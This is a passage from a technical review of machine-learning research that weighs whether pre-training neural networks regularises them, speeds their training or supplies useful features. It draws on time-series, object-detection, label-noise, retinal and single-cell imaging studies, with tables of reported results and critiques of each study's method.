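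Correlation of this kind makes the number of false positives much less predictable. In a simulation in *Controlling bias and inflation in epigenome- and transcriptome-wide association studies*, the average false-positive rate was 5% for uncorrelated tests and 4% for correlated ones, but the standard deviation of the rate was 0.3 percentage points without correlation and 3 with it. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* describes a similar pattern after correction for multiple testing, where most datasets produced no false findings and a few produced a great many. These examples come from genetics, and the correlations among Pu and colleagues' tests may be weaker or stronger. Still, 11 results where we would expect 4.5 by chance are only a hint that some of the effects are real.

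The individual p-values are also less reliable than they look, because the Wilcoxon test assumes that the datasets are independent, and some are not. *Finding Foundation Models for Time Series Classification with a PreText Task* (Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues, 2023) reduced the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the standard univariate collection, to 88. Some of the dropped datasets contained the same series as others, but split differently into training and test sets or with a different number of classes.

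TS2Vec is the best candidate for a real benefit. It accounts for four of the seven gains, which come from two networks on two separate collections of data. A single baseline that scored low by chance therefore cannot explain all four. All four losses come from masking on univariate data.

None of the five combinations with a significant gain in accuracy had a significantly lower training loss. For example, the univariate convolutional network's training loss was 0.013 with TS2Vec and 0.012 when trained from scratch. If these gains are real, they are more consistent with regularisation in the strict sense than with an optimisation effect, although Pu and colleagues present the experiments as evidence against regularisation. Extra data cannot explain the gains, because none were used.

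### The checkpoint mattered more than the start

Among the networks trained from scratch, the multivariate LSTM had the widest gap between peak and early-stopping accuracy, at 7.5 points (75.4% against 67.9%). The largest average effect of pre-training on any of the three measures was 4.8 points. This was for the same network under early stopping, after pre-training with random labels, and it was not significant.

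The gain from random labels probably arose because the from-scratch score was too low, since random labels can hardly have taught the network to recognise anything in the series. The from-scratch runs reached 70.1% at the final epoch, so choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy gave a worse result than taking the last one. At the final epoch, the gain shrinks to 1.0 point.

The small validation sets are a likely cause. A tenth of an average univariate training set is about 47 series, and a tenth of the smallest sets is one or two. With a single validation series, accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

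The networks trained from scratch also showed little late overfitting for pre-training to prevent. In three of the six settings, final-epoch accuracy was higher than early-stopping accuracy, and in the other three it was lower by at most 0.6 points.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A non-significant result means that the data do not rule out an effect of zero, but they may not rule out a useful effect either. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, points out that such a result cannot show whether there is no difference or too little evidence of one. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), who compare pre-trained and random weights in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, also warn against reading non-significant Wilcoxon results as equivalence.

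Whether a change in accuracy was statistically significant depended heavily on the number of datasets. For one combination, a gain of 0.5 points in peak accuracy was significant across 125 univariate datasets, while TS-TCC's 4.5-point gain in the LSTM's early-stopping accuracy was not significant across 25 multivariate datasets. Significance also depended on how consistent the change was across datasets. On univariate data, masking and the triplet task each lowered the transformer's final accuracy by 1.2 points on average, but only the drop from masking was significant.

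Researchers would need to decide how small a difference is negligible, say one percentage point either way, and then calculate the probability that the true difference lies within that range to argue that pre-training makes no practical difference. When *Time for a change* applied this method to pairs of simple classifiers, it could declare only 74 of 341 non-significant pairs practically equivalent. Pu and colleagues did not run such a test, but their univariate averages suggest that any general effect is small, since none changed by more than 2.1 points in either direction.

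The same caution applies to positive findings. The masking task comes from *A Transformer-based Framework for Multivariate Time Series Representation Learning* (Zerveas, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020), which reported that pre-training a transformer on its own training series offers a substantial benefit. Pre-training reportedly helped on 8 of 11 classification datasets, and mean accuracy across ten of them rose from 74.2% to 74.8%. Accuracy on one handwriting dataset rose by 5.4 points, and without that dataset the average gain almost disappears.

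Pu and colleagues tested the same task with the same kind of transformer on 25 multivariate datasets. With pre-training, early-stopping accuracy was 1.0 point higher and peak accuracy was 0.4 points higher, but neither difference was significant. Final-epoch accuracy did not change. These results are close to the classification result of Zerveas and colleagues, who report a benefit where Pu and colleagues report none. Zerveas and colleagues have stronger evidence from regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. On a Beijing air-pollution dataset, pre-training on the same series reduced the typical error from 60.4 to 53.5, but pre-training reduced the error on only three of their six regression datasets.

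### Networks that fit their data poorly

Pu and colleagues also asked whether pre-training helps networks that cannot fit their training data. They shrank the LSTM and the convolutional network to about 3,000 weights and measured training loss again. Pre-training significantly lowered the loss in four of 20 comparisons and raised it in one. We would expect about one significant result by chance. The largest significant reduction was from 0.490 to 0.462.

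They conclude that pre-training can improve optimisation in small, under-fitted networks, but the evidence is weak. One of the four reductions in loss came from pre-training on random labels. The only increase came from masking, which lowered the same small LSTM's loss on univariate data. The comparison with training from scratch also omits later test accuracy for these networks, so it does not show whether a better fit led to better predictions.

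The transformer has about 400,000 weights, which should be plenty for a few hundred series, yet its training loss stayed high. On univariate data, the loss was 0.487, equivalent to always giving the correct class a probability of about 61%. The corresponding probability for the convolutional network is 99%. If the transformer was stuck, the optimisation account predicts that a better start would help a lot, but pre-training did not significantly lower its loss with any task. The loss may have stayed high because the transformer was learning slowly or because the shared training settings suited it badly.

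Pre-training also did not make the transformer train faster, so Pu and colleagues suggest that it accelerates only networks that can fit their data. The results for the small networks mostly support this, since only 3 of their 20 first-epoch comparisons showed a significant gain, all for the convolutional network on multivariate data. However, a network can under-fit because it has too few weights or because it trains badly, and the experiments include only one network that trains badly.

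### About thirty times more pre-training data

In a further test, Pu and colleagues did pre-train on outside data, adding series from other datasets of the same type. For a dataset of beef spectra, for instance, they added the series from all the other food datasets. They did this for food, electrocardiograms and image outlines, which enlarged the pre-training sets by factors of 31, 28 and 38 on average.

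The table compares average results on the enlarged and original sets across 21 datasets. Each range covers the four unsupervised tasks, and the number in brackets is how many of the four changes were significant.

| Network | Change in training loss | Change in early-stopping accuracy (points) | Change in first-epoch accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.005 to −0.004 (1) | +3.7 to +5.0 (0) | +2.5 to +4.4 (2) |
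| Convolutional | −0.035 to −0.014 (1) | +0.7 to +3.6 (1) | +4.2 to +6.7 (3) |
| Transformer | −0.020 to −0.007 (0) | −0.4 to +0.5 (0) | +0.6 to +2.3 (0) |
| Small LSTM | −0.014 to −0.008 (2) | +0.3 to +1.6 (0) | −0.2 to +0.6 (0) |
| Small convolutional | −0.060 to −0.044 (4) | +1.9 to +3.9 (0) | +0.5 to +2.5 (0) |

Pu and colleagues conclude that more pre-training data strengthen existing advantages such as speed but do not improve generalisation. The second claim is too strong. Early-stopping accuracy rose in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the LSTM's gains were larger than almost any effect in the main experiments. Only one of the 20 differences was significant, but a test on 21 datasets has little power.

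With more datasets, a much smaller benefit can be statistically significant. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues pre-trained the first half of a convolutional network on all the datasets of one type together, teaching it to recognise which dataset a series came from. They then added a second half with random weights and fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset. Pre-training and fine-tuning took 750 epochs each, and the baseline trained from scratch for 1,500. The pre-trained version did better on 48 of 88 datasets and worse on 23 (p ≈ 0.0009), but the average gain, calculated from their breakdown by type, was only about 0.6 points. The gains came mostly on datasets with fewer than 1,000 training series, where they would be expected whether pre-training acts as a regulariser or provides useful features.

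In Pu and colleagues' experiment, pre-training with the additional data led to a lower training loss than pre-training on the original sets in all 20 comparisons, and the difference was significant in eight. The additional data therefore helped the networks fit their training series, which is an optimisation effect. If the gains in accuracy are real, the additional data still does not count as a regulariser in the strict sense, because it also lowered training loss.

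Two features of the design may have favoured the enlarged sets. First, Pu and colleagues added both the training and the test series of the other datasets, and some datasets in the archive share series. FaceAll and FacesUCR, for example, contain the same face outlines, split differently into training and test sets. A network could therefore have been pre-trained on some of the series it was later tested on, though without their labels. Second, if pre-training still lasted 100 epochs, a set 30 times larger meant about 30 times as many updates, and longer training alone could explain some of the difference.

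Other studies of the same archives also suggest that the amount of pre-training data matters. In *Toward a Foundation Model for Time Series Data*, Yeh, Dai and colleagues (2023) pre-trained on half the series from all 128 UCR datasets at once. Average rank improved in 14 of 20 combinations of network and method, most of all for recurrent networks such as the LSTM, and they attribute this to smoother convergence. However, their procedure favoured pre-training. According to a footnote, they used validation accuracy to choose both the epoch and whether to start from pre-trained or random weights, so a "pre-trained" result could come from a network trained from scratch.

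In *A Systematic Evaluation of Generated Time Series*, Der, Yeh and colleagues (2024) returned to pre-training on each dataset separately. With real series, pre-training worsened the average rank in 10 of 16 cases. Replacing those series with a larger number of artificial ones usually improved the results, particularly for small datasets. Pu and colleagues' main experiments may therefore have used too few series for the models to learn much from pre-training.

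### Which datasets benefited

Averages can hide large gains on a few datasets, so Pu and colleagues looked for these separately. For every dataset and network, they used the best of five from-scratch results as a tougher baseline. They counted a dataset as benefiting if pre-training beat that baseline by more than 15% in relative terms, for example by raising accuracy from 60% to above 69%.

They then measured the overlap between lists of datasets that benefited, dividing the number of datasets on both lists by the length of the longer list. For example, lists of 20 and 25 datasets with 10 in common have an overlap of 0.4. For the LSTM and the convolutional network, most pairs of unsupervised tasks had overlaps above 0.4, and some had overlaps above 0.8. When they kept the task and changed the network, the overlaps were only 0.19 to 0.30 on univariate data and 0.13 to 0.23 on multivariate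 data.

Pu and colleagues infer that whether a dataset benefits depends more on the network than on the pre-training task. The overlaps between the lists support this, but the method exaggerates the difference. Different tasks on the same network share a from-scratch baseline, so a dataset on which that baseline is poor can appear on the list for every task. Changing the network also changes the baseline. The 15% rule excludes any dataset on which the baseline exceeds 87%, since a 15% improvement would take accuracy above 100%. The lists therefore tend to contain datasets on which a particular network does badly from scratch, and these differ between networks.

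The task still had some influence on which datasets benefited. On univariate data, the overlap between networks was 0.30 for masking and 0.25 for TS2Vec, compared with 0.20 for random labels and 0.14 for additional random starts. Masking thus tended to help the same datasets across networks, even though it was the only task that significantly lowered average accuracy.

For some datasets that benefited from each of two pre-training tasks, the two sets of pre-trained weights were further apart than average. This is weak evidence that very different starting points can be equally good, because the distance between weights is a poor guide to what networks compute. Erhan and colleagues compared outputs instead for this reason.

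Pu and colleagues also tried to predict whether pre-training would help. They considered eight factors, including the length of the series, the number of pre-training series, the size of the weights, how well the network had learned the pre-training task, and how far its weights had moved. They correlated each factor with the benefit across the univariate datasets, for every combination of the four unsupervised tasks and three networks. They marked 4 of the 96 correlations as significant, about as many as chance would produce, and called the result "rather disappointing". The strongest correlation was 0.23, which would explain roughly 5% of the variation in ranks.

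One of the eight factors, the number of pre-training series, bears directly on the regulariser account because in the main experiments it is also the number of labelled series. An ordinary regulariser should help less as labelled data increase, so all 12 correlations with this factor should be negative. Seven were negative and five were positive. The most negative, −0.225, was for the convolutional network with TS2Vec, also one of the combinations with significant gains. That fits the prediction, but it is one result picked out of 12, and Pu and colleagues do not mark it as significant.

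### How directly the results contradict the 2010 paper

In Erhan and colleagues' experiments with one or two hidden layers, pre-training cut the error rate on MNIST by more than a fifth, from about 1.8% to 1.4%. The univariate convolutional network misclassified 27.6% of the test series under early stopping, so a similar proportional benefit would have been about 6 points. The best pre-training task gained only 1.9 points, so pre-training clearly helped less, in proportion, than it had on MNIST. However, the tests could easily have missed a benefit of 0.4 points, the absolute gain on MNIST.

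The two studies also differ in ways that could affect the outcome. Pu and colleagues used newer kinds of network and pre-trained each one as a whole instead of layer by layer. They typically pre-trained on a few hundred series, while the other study used tens of thousands of digits. A regulariser should help more when the training set is small, but here the small sets also limited what the network could learn from pre-training.

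The study tested each network at no more than two sizes, so the results are weak evidence on the prediction that larger networks benefit more. It also compared accuracies at selected epochs. Comparing test loss at equal training loss, as Erhan and colleagues did, would have tested the strict claim more directly.

Pu and colleagues say their conclusions apply mainly to medium-sized networks with limited pre-training data, and encourage others to try larger models and more data. Within those limits, they give good reason to doubt that unsupervised pre-training on a network's own training data regularises deep networks in general. The case against a benefit from outside data is much weaker, because it depends on 21 datasets where accuracy usually went up.

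## In image recognition, does pre-training raise final accuracy or only speed up training?

Researchers have tested pre-training on outside data far more thoroughly in image recognition than in time series, using datasets of a thousand to more than 100,000 labelled images. On large object-detection datasets, ImageNet pre-training has mostly saved training time. It has raised final accuracy where labels were scarce, and two studies from 2025 and 2026 also found gains on large sets of medical and cell images. Most of these studies report accuracy but not training loss. Their results can often rule out a mere gain in speed, but they seldom show whether pre-training acted strictly as a regulariser or helped through features learned on the extra images.

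### Why unsupervised pre-training fell out of use

Layer-by-layer pre-training became uncommon in vision soon after Erhan and colleagues' paper, largely because training from scratch improved. Sigmoid units had been part of what made training from scratch difficult. Gradient descent adjusts the lower layers using an error signal passed down through the upper ones, and each sigmoid layer multiplies that signal by the slope of its curve, which is at most 1/4. After five layers, at most a thousandth of the signal is left unless large weights make up for the loss. A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 whenever it is active, so it does not shrink the signal.

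The random starting weights were also too small. Erhan and colleagues used weights with a variance of 1/(3k) for a unit with k inputs. The weighted sum of the inputs then has, on average, a third of the squared size of a single input, so the signal fades from layer to layer. Later schemes choose the variance so that the signal keeps its size. Saxe and colleagues list carefully scaled weights, better optimisers and convolutional designs among the techniques that had made pre-training unnecessary for the best results by 2013. In the papers they reviewed, pre-training still improved both optimisation and generalisation when combined with these techniques.

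Dropout and data augmentation offered other ways to regularise a network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that no unit can rely too much on particular others. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each image, such as shifted or mirrored ones. ImageNet also supplied so many labelled photographs that researchers had less reason to train networks on unlabelled ones.

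Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, tested whether unsupervised pre-training was still useful. They trained a convolutional network with rectified linear units as an auto-encoder on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then fine-tuned it on labelled subsets of different sizes. The table gives test accuracy for the experiments in which they also shifted the images slightly at random.

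| Labelled images | Unlabelled images per labelled one | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 47.0% | 55.5% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 82.7% | 83.6% |

Without the shifts, pre-training raised accuracy by 4.1 points with 1,000 labelled images and lowered it by 0.7 points with all 50,000 labelled. The test set has 10,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the 0.7-point drop could be due to chance.

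Paine and colleagues describe the pattern in terms of the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images. But they varied only the number of labels, so the experiment can't show whether the gains depend on having many unlabelled images or only on having few labelled ones. With all 50,000 images labelled, pre-training used no additional images, as in Erhan and colleagues' work on MNIST, and it raised or lowered accuracy by less than a point. The large gains came only when pre-training used images that weren't used in fine-tuning. That fits the features account, but a regulariser should also help most when labels are scarce. Pre-training on just the 1,000 labelled images would have distinguished the two explanations.

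### How long training from scratch takes to catch up

Supervised pre-training on ImageNet replaced unsupervised pre-training and became routine. Kaiming He and colleagues tested it on COCO, an object-detection dataset with about 118,000 training images, and made two changes so that the comparison with randomly initialised networks would be fair.

One change was to batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the current batch. Detectors work on large images, so only a few fit in a batch and the averages are unreliable. A pre-trained network can keep its averages from ImageNet, but a network that starts from random weights has none. He and colleagues therefore gave both networks forms of normalisation that avoid this problem. The other change was to train longer. The table shows average precision for two sizes of ResNet.

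| Training steps on COCO | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, pre-trained | ResNet-101, from scratch | ResNet-101, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

Pre-training gave a gain of about 3.5 points after 180,000 steps, but no gain after 540,000. This is the clearest evidence that pre-training speeds up training without raising final accuracy. The speed-up saves computation only if someone else has already done the pre-training, because ImageNet pre-training plus the shortest run on COCO processes about as many pixels as the longest run from scratch.

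He and colleagues also trained their largest network, which needs about four times the computation of ResNet-101. It scored 50.9 on COCO when trained from scratch and 50.3 with pre-training. If pre-training were acting as a regulariser here, this network should have benefited most.

In classification, the saving in time can be larger. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 convolutional networks on 12 datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. One of the networks, Inception v4, took an average of 1,151 steps to reach 90% of the best odds of a correct answer when fine-tuned and 19,531 when trained from scratch, a 17-fold difference. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2020) reports speed-ups of 1.3 to 8 times. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning also gave higher accuracy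 than training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset.

### How many labels it takes

To find out when training from scratch falls behind, He and colleagues cut down the COCO training set. For each size, they searched for the best settings for the pre-trained network and used the same settings to train from scratch, which favours pre-training.

| COCO training images | From scratch | Pre-trained |
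|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |

The effect of pre-training changes at a threshold somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 images. Above it, these results support the view that pre-training only speeds up training. Below it, pre-training improves final accuracy, and better optimisation can't be the reason because the training losses were equal in the run with 1,000 images.

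The number of images is only a rough guide, however. On PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset with 15,000 training images, the from-scratch network scored 77.6 and the pre-trained one 82.7, even though the from-scratch network trained for eight times as many steps. He and colleagues suspect that VOC has too few labelled objects, with an average of 2.3 per image compared with about 7 in COCO. VOC's total of about 35,000 objects supports this explanation, since it falls between the 25,000 in 3,500 COCO images and the 70,000 in 10,000.

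Zoph and colleagues found a higher threshold on COCO itself. They used heavy augmentation and a different detector built on EfficientNet-B7, a stronger network than the ResNets. They also tried a second set of pre-trained weights, trained on 300 million unlabelled images as well as ImageNet.

| Share of COCO labels | From scratch | Pre-trained on ImageNet | Pre-trained on ImageNet and 300 million more images |
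|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | 35.9 |
| 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | 39.9 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 43.8 |

Pre-training still added 2.6 points with a fifth of COCO, about 24,000 images, although He and colleagues' networks needed fewer than half as many to catch up without it. The number of images needed evidently depends on the network and the training method. The additional 300 million images doubled the gain to 5.2 points at the smallest size and made little difference at the others, which favours the features account.

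On other tasks, training from scratch can match pre-training with much less data. In Kornblith and colleagues' tests on FGVC Aircraft, where the network has to identify the model of an aeroplane, training from scratch did so with only 1,600 images, or 16 per class.

### Can other regularisers replace pre-training?

On MNIST, L1 and L2 penalties gave only a little of the benefit of pre-training. Dropout and augmentation are stronger regularisers for images. If they help in the same way as pre-training, each of the three should help less when combined with another than it does alone.

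Paine and colleagues found that pre-training raised accuracy when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, pre-training alone added 4.1 percentage points, augmentation 2.7 and dropout 0.6. All three together added 15.9 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. With all 50,000 labels, the network reached 86.7% accuracy with augmentation and dropout, and 86.4% with pre-training as well.

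They found that the benefits of pre-training and data augmentation partly overlapped on STL-10, which has 100,000 unlabelled images. They trained on 1,000 labelled images at a time. With dropout and basic augmentation, pre-training raised accuracy from 62.0% to 65.9%. Randomly changing the colours as well raised the from-scratch network to 68.5%, a larger gain than pre-training had given, and cut the gain from pre-training by about half, to 1.7 points.

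Zoph and colleagues tested augmentation more systematically, at four strengths on the full COCO training set. The weakest only flips, resizes and crops the images, while the strongest rescales them over a much wider range and applies random combinations of other distortions. They trained each network until further training stopped helping.

| Augmentation | From scratch | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
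|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| Second | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| Third | 43.9 | 43.2 |
| Strongest | 44.3 | 43.3 |

Stronger augmentation removed the small benefit of pre-training, as expected if both were regularisers. But a redundant regulariser should make no difference, and here pre-training lowered accuracy by a full point. The networks had stopped improving, so too little training does not explain the drop. The starting weights apparently still influenced where training ended, even with 118,000 labelled images and heavy augmentation. Erhan and colleagues' idea of basins predicts this lasting influence, although here the pre-trained basin was the worse one.

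Augmentation could not replace pre-training when labels were few. With a fifth of the COCO labels, pre-training added 2.6 points even when combined with the strongest augmentation. The gap was larger in PASCAL segmentation, where the network assigns every pixel to an object class and has only about 1,500 training images. Zoph and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. It was 41.5% without a good pre-trained network and 85% or more with one.

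These results support the regulariser account only when labelled images are plentiful, because other regularisers can then replace pre-training. Distorting the available images when there are few of them evidently does not provide everything that pre-training on a million other photographs can.

### When ImageNet teaches the wrong distinctions

Kornblith and colleagues found that pre-training raised the accuracy of Inception v4, the best network on both Stanford Cars and FGVC Aircraft, only from 92.7% to 93.3% on Cars and from 88.8% to 89.0% on Aircraft. A regulariser should have helped more, because both datasets are small and have many classes. Cars has 8,144 training images for 196 makes and models, about 42 per class.

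ImageNet's labels may explain why pre-training helped less on Stanford Cars than on a dataset of cat and dog breeds. ImageNet has plenty of car images (12,455, more than Stanford Cars itself), but it sorts them into only ten broad classes, such as sports car. A network can learn to recognise those classes without noticing the details that separate one model year from the next. ImageNet's labels match the cat and dog breeds more closely. This pattern fits well with the view that pre-training helps by supplying useful features, and is hard to explain if pre-training is a general-purpose constraint.

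In detection, a network must locate objects precisely, and Zoph and colleagues suggest that good features for classifying ImageNet photographs may discard position. Results from Kaiming He and colleagues are consistent with this. When they counted a detection as correct only if the predicted box closely matched the true one, their networks trained from scratch beat the pre-trained ones by 0.8 to 1.0 points, a wider margin than on the standard score.

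Zoph and colleagues used self-training to show that ImageNet's images still contain information a detector can use. They trained a detector on COCO, used it to draw and name boxes on ImageNet images, and trained a new detector on both sets, ignoring ImageNet's own labels. With heavy augmentation, this added 1.3 points on the full COCO set, whereas pre-training on the same images lowered the score by 1.0. With a fifth of the COCO labels, self-training added 3.4 points to a detector trained from scratch and 2.7 to a pre-trained one. Pre-training therefore captures only part of the useful information in the extra images. Leaving out ImageNet's labels during pre-training did not help, as unsupervised and supervised pre-training each lowered a ResNet-50's score by 0.7 points.

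Larger pre-training sets do not remove this limit. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, collected results from more than 4,800 networks that other researchers had pre-trained on 14 million or 303 million labelled images. For most tests they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its features, using up to 25 labelled images per class. As networks got better at the pre-training task, accuracy on the new tasks levelled off, often well short of 100%. The researchers describe the best results with

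e_new = k · (e_pre)^α + e_IR

where e_pre and e_new are the error rates on the pre-training task and the new task, k and α are constants, and e_IR is the error that would remain if the pre-training error fell to zero. As an invented example, take k = 0.5, α = 1 and e_IR = 0.1. Halving the pre-training error from 40% to 20% then lowers the new error from 30% to 20%, but even perfect pre-training leaves it at 10%.

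The remaining error changed with the pre-training dataset and the number of labelled examples, so it did not come only from ambiguity in the new task. On slides of bowel tissue and aerial photographs of land use, where accuracy levelled off early, features from a middle layer worked as well as or better than those from the last layer. The top layers had apparently specialised in distinctions that were not useful for these tasks. Abnar and colleagues' results support the features account, but mostly for frozen networks. They provide little evidence about training speed or about pre-training as a starting point for further training.

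### Training on wrong labels

Wrong labels make overfitting easy to see, because a network that fits them perfectly has memorised mistakes. If pre-training only sped up training or improved optimisation, it could therefore make the network's predictions worse. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained a network from scratch on images with 60% of the labels wrong and found that its test performance eventually deteriorated as it memorised the wrong labels.

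They then compared networks with and without pre-training on a small-image version of ImageNet. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones, in steps of ten percentage points, and calculated the area under the test error curve, which is roughly the average error across these levels. Pre-training reduced it from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100. When the researchers removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pre-training data, the CIFAR-10 figure was 14.5%, so the gain did not depend on having already learned those classes.

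The two kinds of network were trained differently, which weakens this apparently strong evidence that pre-training acts as a regulariser. The pre-trained networks trained for 10 epochs with an initial step size of 0.001, and the others for 100 epochs with an initial step size of 0.1. The number of steps multiplied by the step size was therefore about 1,000 times smaller for the pre-trained networks, so fine-tuning kept them much closer to their starting weights.

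Some of the resistance to wrong labels must therefore come from training briefly with a small step size. A network with random weights would have learned very little from such training. The most likely explanation combines two of the accounts: the pre-trained features are good enough that fine-tuning can stop before the network memorises the wrong labels. To find out whether starting from pre-trained weights also protects a network during long training, Hendrycks and colleagues would have had to fine-tune for 100 epochs at the larger step size too.

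Measuring accuracy only on clean images can miss this kind of benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks on images with tiny distortions designed to cause errors. A network trained this way from scratch classified every distorted CIFAR-10 training image correctly but only 45.8% of the distorted test images. Pre-training on distorted ImageNet images raised accuracy on the distorted test images to 57.4%, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at about 87%. Fine-tuning was again very short, at five epochs.

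The protection also depends on the type of image. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) uses simulated human raters whose mistakes depend on the image. As the raters' error rate rose, pre-trained networks lost accuracy more slowly than networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cats and dogs. But ImageNet pre-training brought no improvement on PatchCamelyon, a set of lymph-node tissue images. If pre-training were only a constraint that made wrong labels harder to memorise, it should have helped there too.

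### Gains on retinal scans and single cells

He and colleagues' results suggest that pre-training should stop mattering once there are tens of thousands of labelled images, but two recent studies found otherwise. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) compared pre-trained and randomly initialised networks on four kinds of retinal diagnosis. They trained each network for 100 epochs in batches of 256. The table gives the average gain from pre-training in percentage points, the gain for one network that they trained both with and without pre-training, and an upper limit on the number of updates, calculated from dataset size.

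| Task | Images | Average gain | Gain for one matched network | Most updates possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, from cross-sectional scans | 24,000 | 5.2 | 8.8 (ViT-base) | 9,400 |
| Diabetic macular oedema, from photographs | 2,264 | 10.7 | 20.3 (SwinV2-tiny) | 900 |
| Glaucoma, from photographs | 114,381 | 9.1 | 19.9 (SwinV2-tiny) | 45,000 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, from photographs | 143,669 | 18.4 | 14.0 (SwinV2-tiny) | 56,000 |

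The average gains come from comparing groups with different architectures. For each task, the pre-trained group includes four or five networks with no counterpart trained from scratch, some of which have 303 million weights and were pre-trained on retinal images. Comparisons within the same architecture are better evidence, and they also show large gains.

Faster training could explain much of the gain on macular oedema, the smallest dataset. Kornblith and colleagues' networks, also trained in batches of 256, needed about 19,500 updates from scratch to get close to their best results, while the macular oedema networks had at most 900. Speed is a less convincing explanation for the gains on glaucoma and retinopathy, where the networks had tens of thousands of updates. Late overfitting does not explain the gains either, because Isztl and colleagues report each network's best validation accuracy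 in any epoch. However, they used almost no augmentation, which could have held back the from-scratch networks throughout training. The results on the two largest datasets therefore suggest a real gain in final accuracy under these conditions, but without training losses they do not show whether it came from better optimisation, strict regularisation or extra information.

Isztl and colleagues also report that accuracy varied two to four times less among the pre-trained networks. Their retinal study used a single seed and compared different architectures, whereas Erhan and colleagues measured variation across random seeds. The result suggests that the choice of architecture matters less after pre-training, which the features account would explain at least as well as regularisation.

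Graemer and Di Caprio (2026) make a more carefully matched comparison in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer, with three random seeds each, to identify which of eight cell lines a cell belongs to from a microscope image. Networks that started from random weights could train for up to 200 epochs, and pre-trained ones for up to 50. The networks trained from scratch could also go longer without improving before training was stopped early.

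| Network | From scratch | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 (convolutional) | 88.0% ± 0.1 | 91.4% ± 0.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 87.8% ± 0.3 | 90.5% ± 0.5 |

The gains of 3.4 and 2.7 points are several times the spread between seeds. Pre-training also mattered more than network size, since a pre-trained EfficientNet-B0, with about a seventh as many weights as the B5, reached 90.0%. Pre-training did not reduce the spread between seeds in either network, although three seeds are too few to measure that spread well.

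A longer limit on training makes faster training an unlikely explanation for the gain. A shortage of labels also seems unlikely, because the dataset contains about 1.2 million cell images. But these come from only 5,239 microscope pictures, and cells from the same picture share its lighting and focus, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. ImageNet's images are far more varied, and Graemer and Di Caprio attribute the gain to structure that transfers from them. This features account is plausible, but the gain is also consistent with regularisation.

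The three-point gain could also be an optimisation effect. The pre-trained and from-scratch networks used the same step size, 0.0001, and only light augmentation, whereas Kornblith and colleagues searched for the best step size when fine-tuning and used a similar procedure when training from scratch. A step size that suits fine-tuning may be too small for random weights, and early stopping could then end a run on a plateau well before the 200-epoch limit. Repeating the from-scratch runs with larger steps and stronger augmentation would show how much of the gain remains.

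## What in the pre-trained weights does the work?

Graemer and Di Caprio's three-point gain had several possible explanations because pre-trained weights differ from random ones in their scale, their position in the loss landscape, the features they encode, and the information they carry from the pre-training data. Researchers have tried to separate these factors by initialising networks with weights that keep some of these properties but not others.

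| Starting weights | What they keep | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers with the mean and variance of pre-trained weights | Scale | Features and location |
| Pre-trained lower layers, random upper layers | Simple features | Complex features |
| Weights trained on images with random labels | Statistics of the images | Any link to what the images show |
| Weights trained on artificial sequences | General patterns, such as repetition | All real data |
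| Weights trained on the target inputs without labels | Features and location | Outside data |
| Weights trained on half of the labelled target data | Features for the very same task | Outside data |

### Keeping only the scale

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, studied ImageNet pre-training for two medical tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and diagnosing five conditions from chest X-rays. To create one starting point, they drew each layer's weights independently from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as that layer's pre-trained weights. This keeps the scale of each layer but destroys every learned feature.

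The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on the retinal images, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training images | Random weights | Scale only | Pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
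| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

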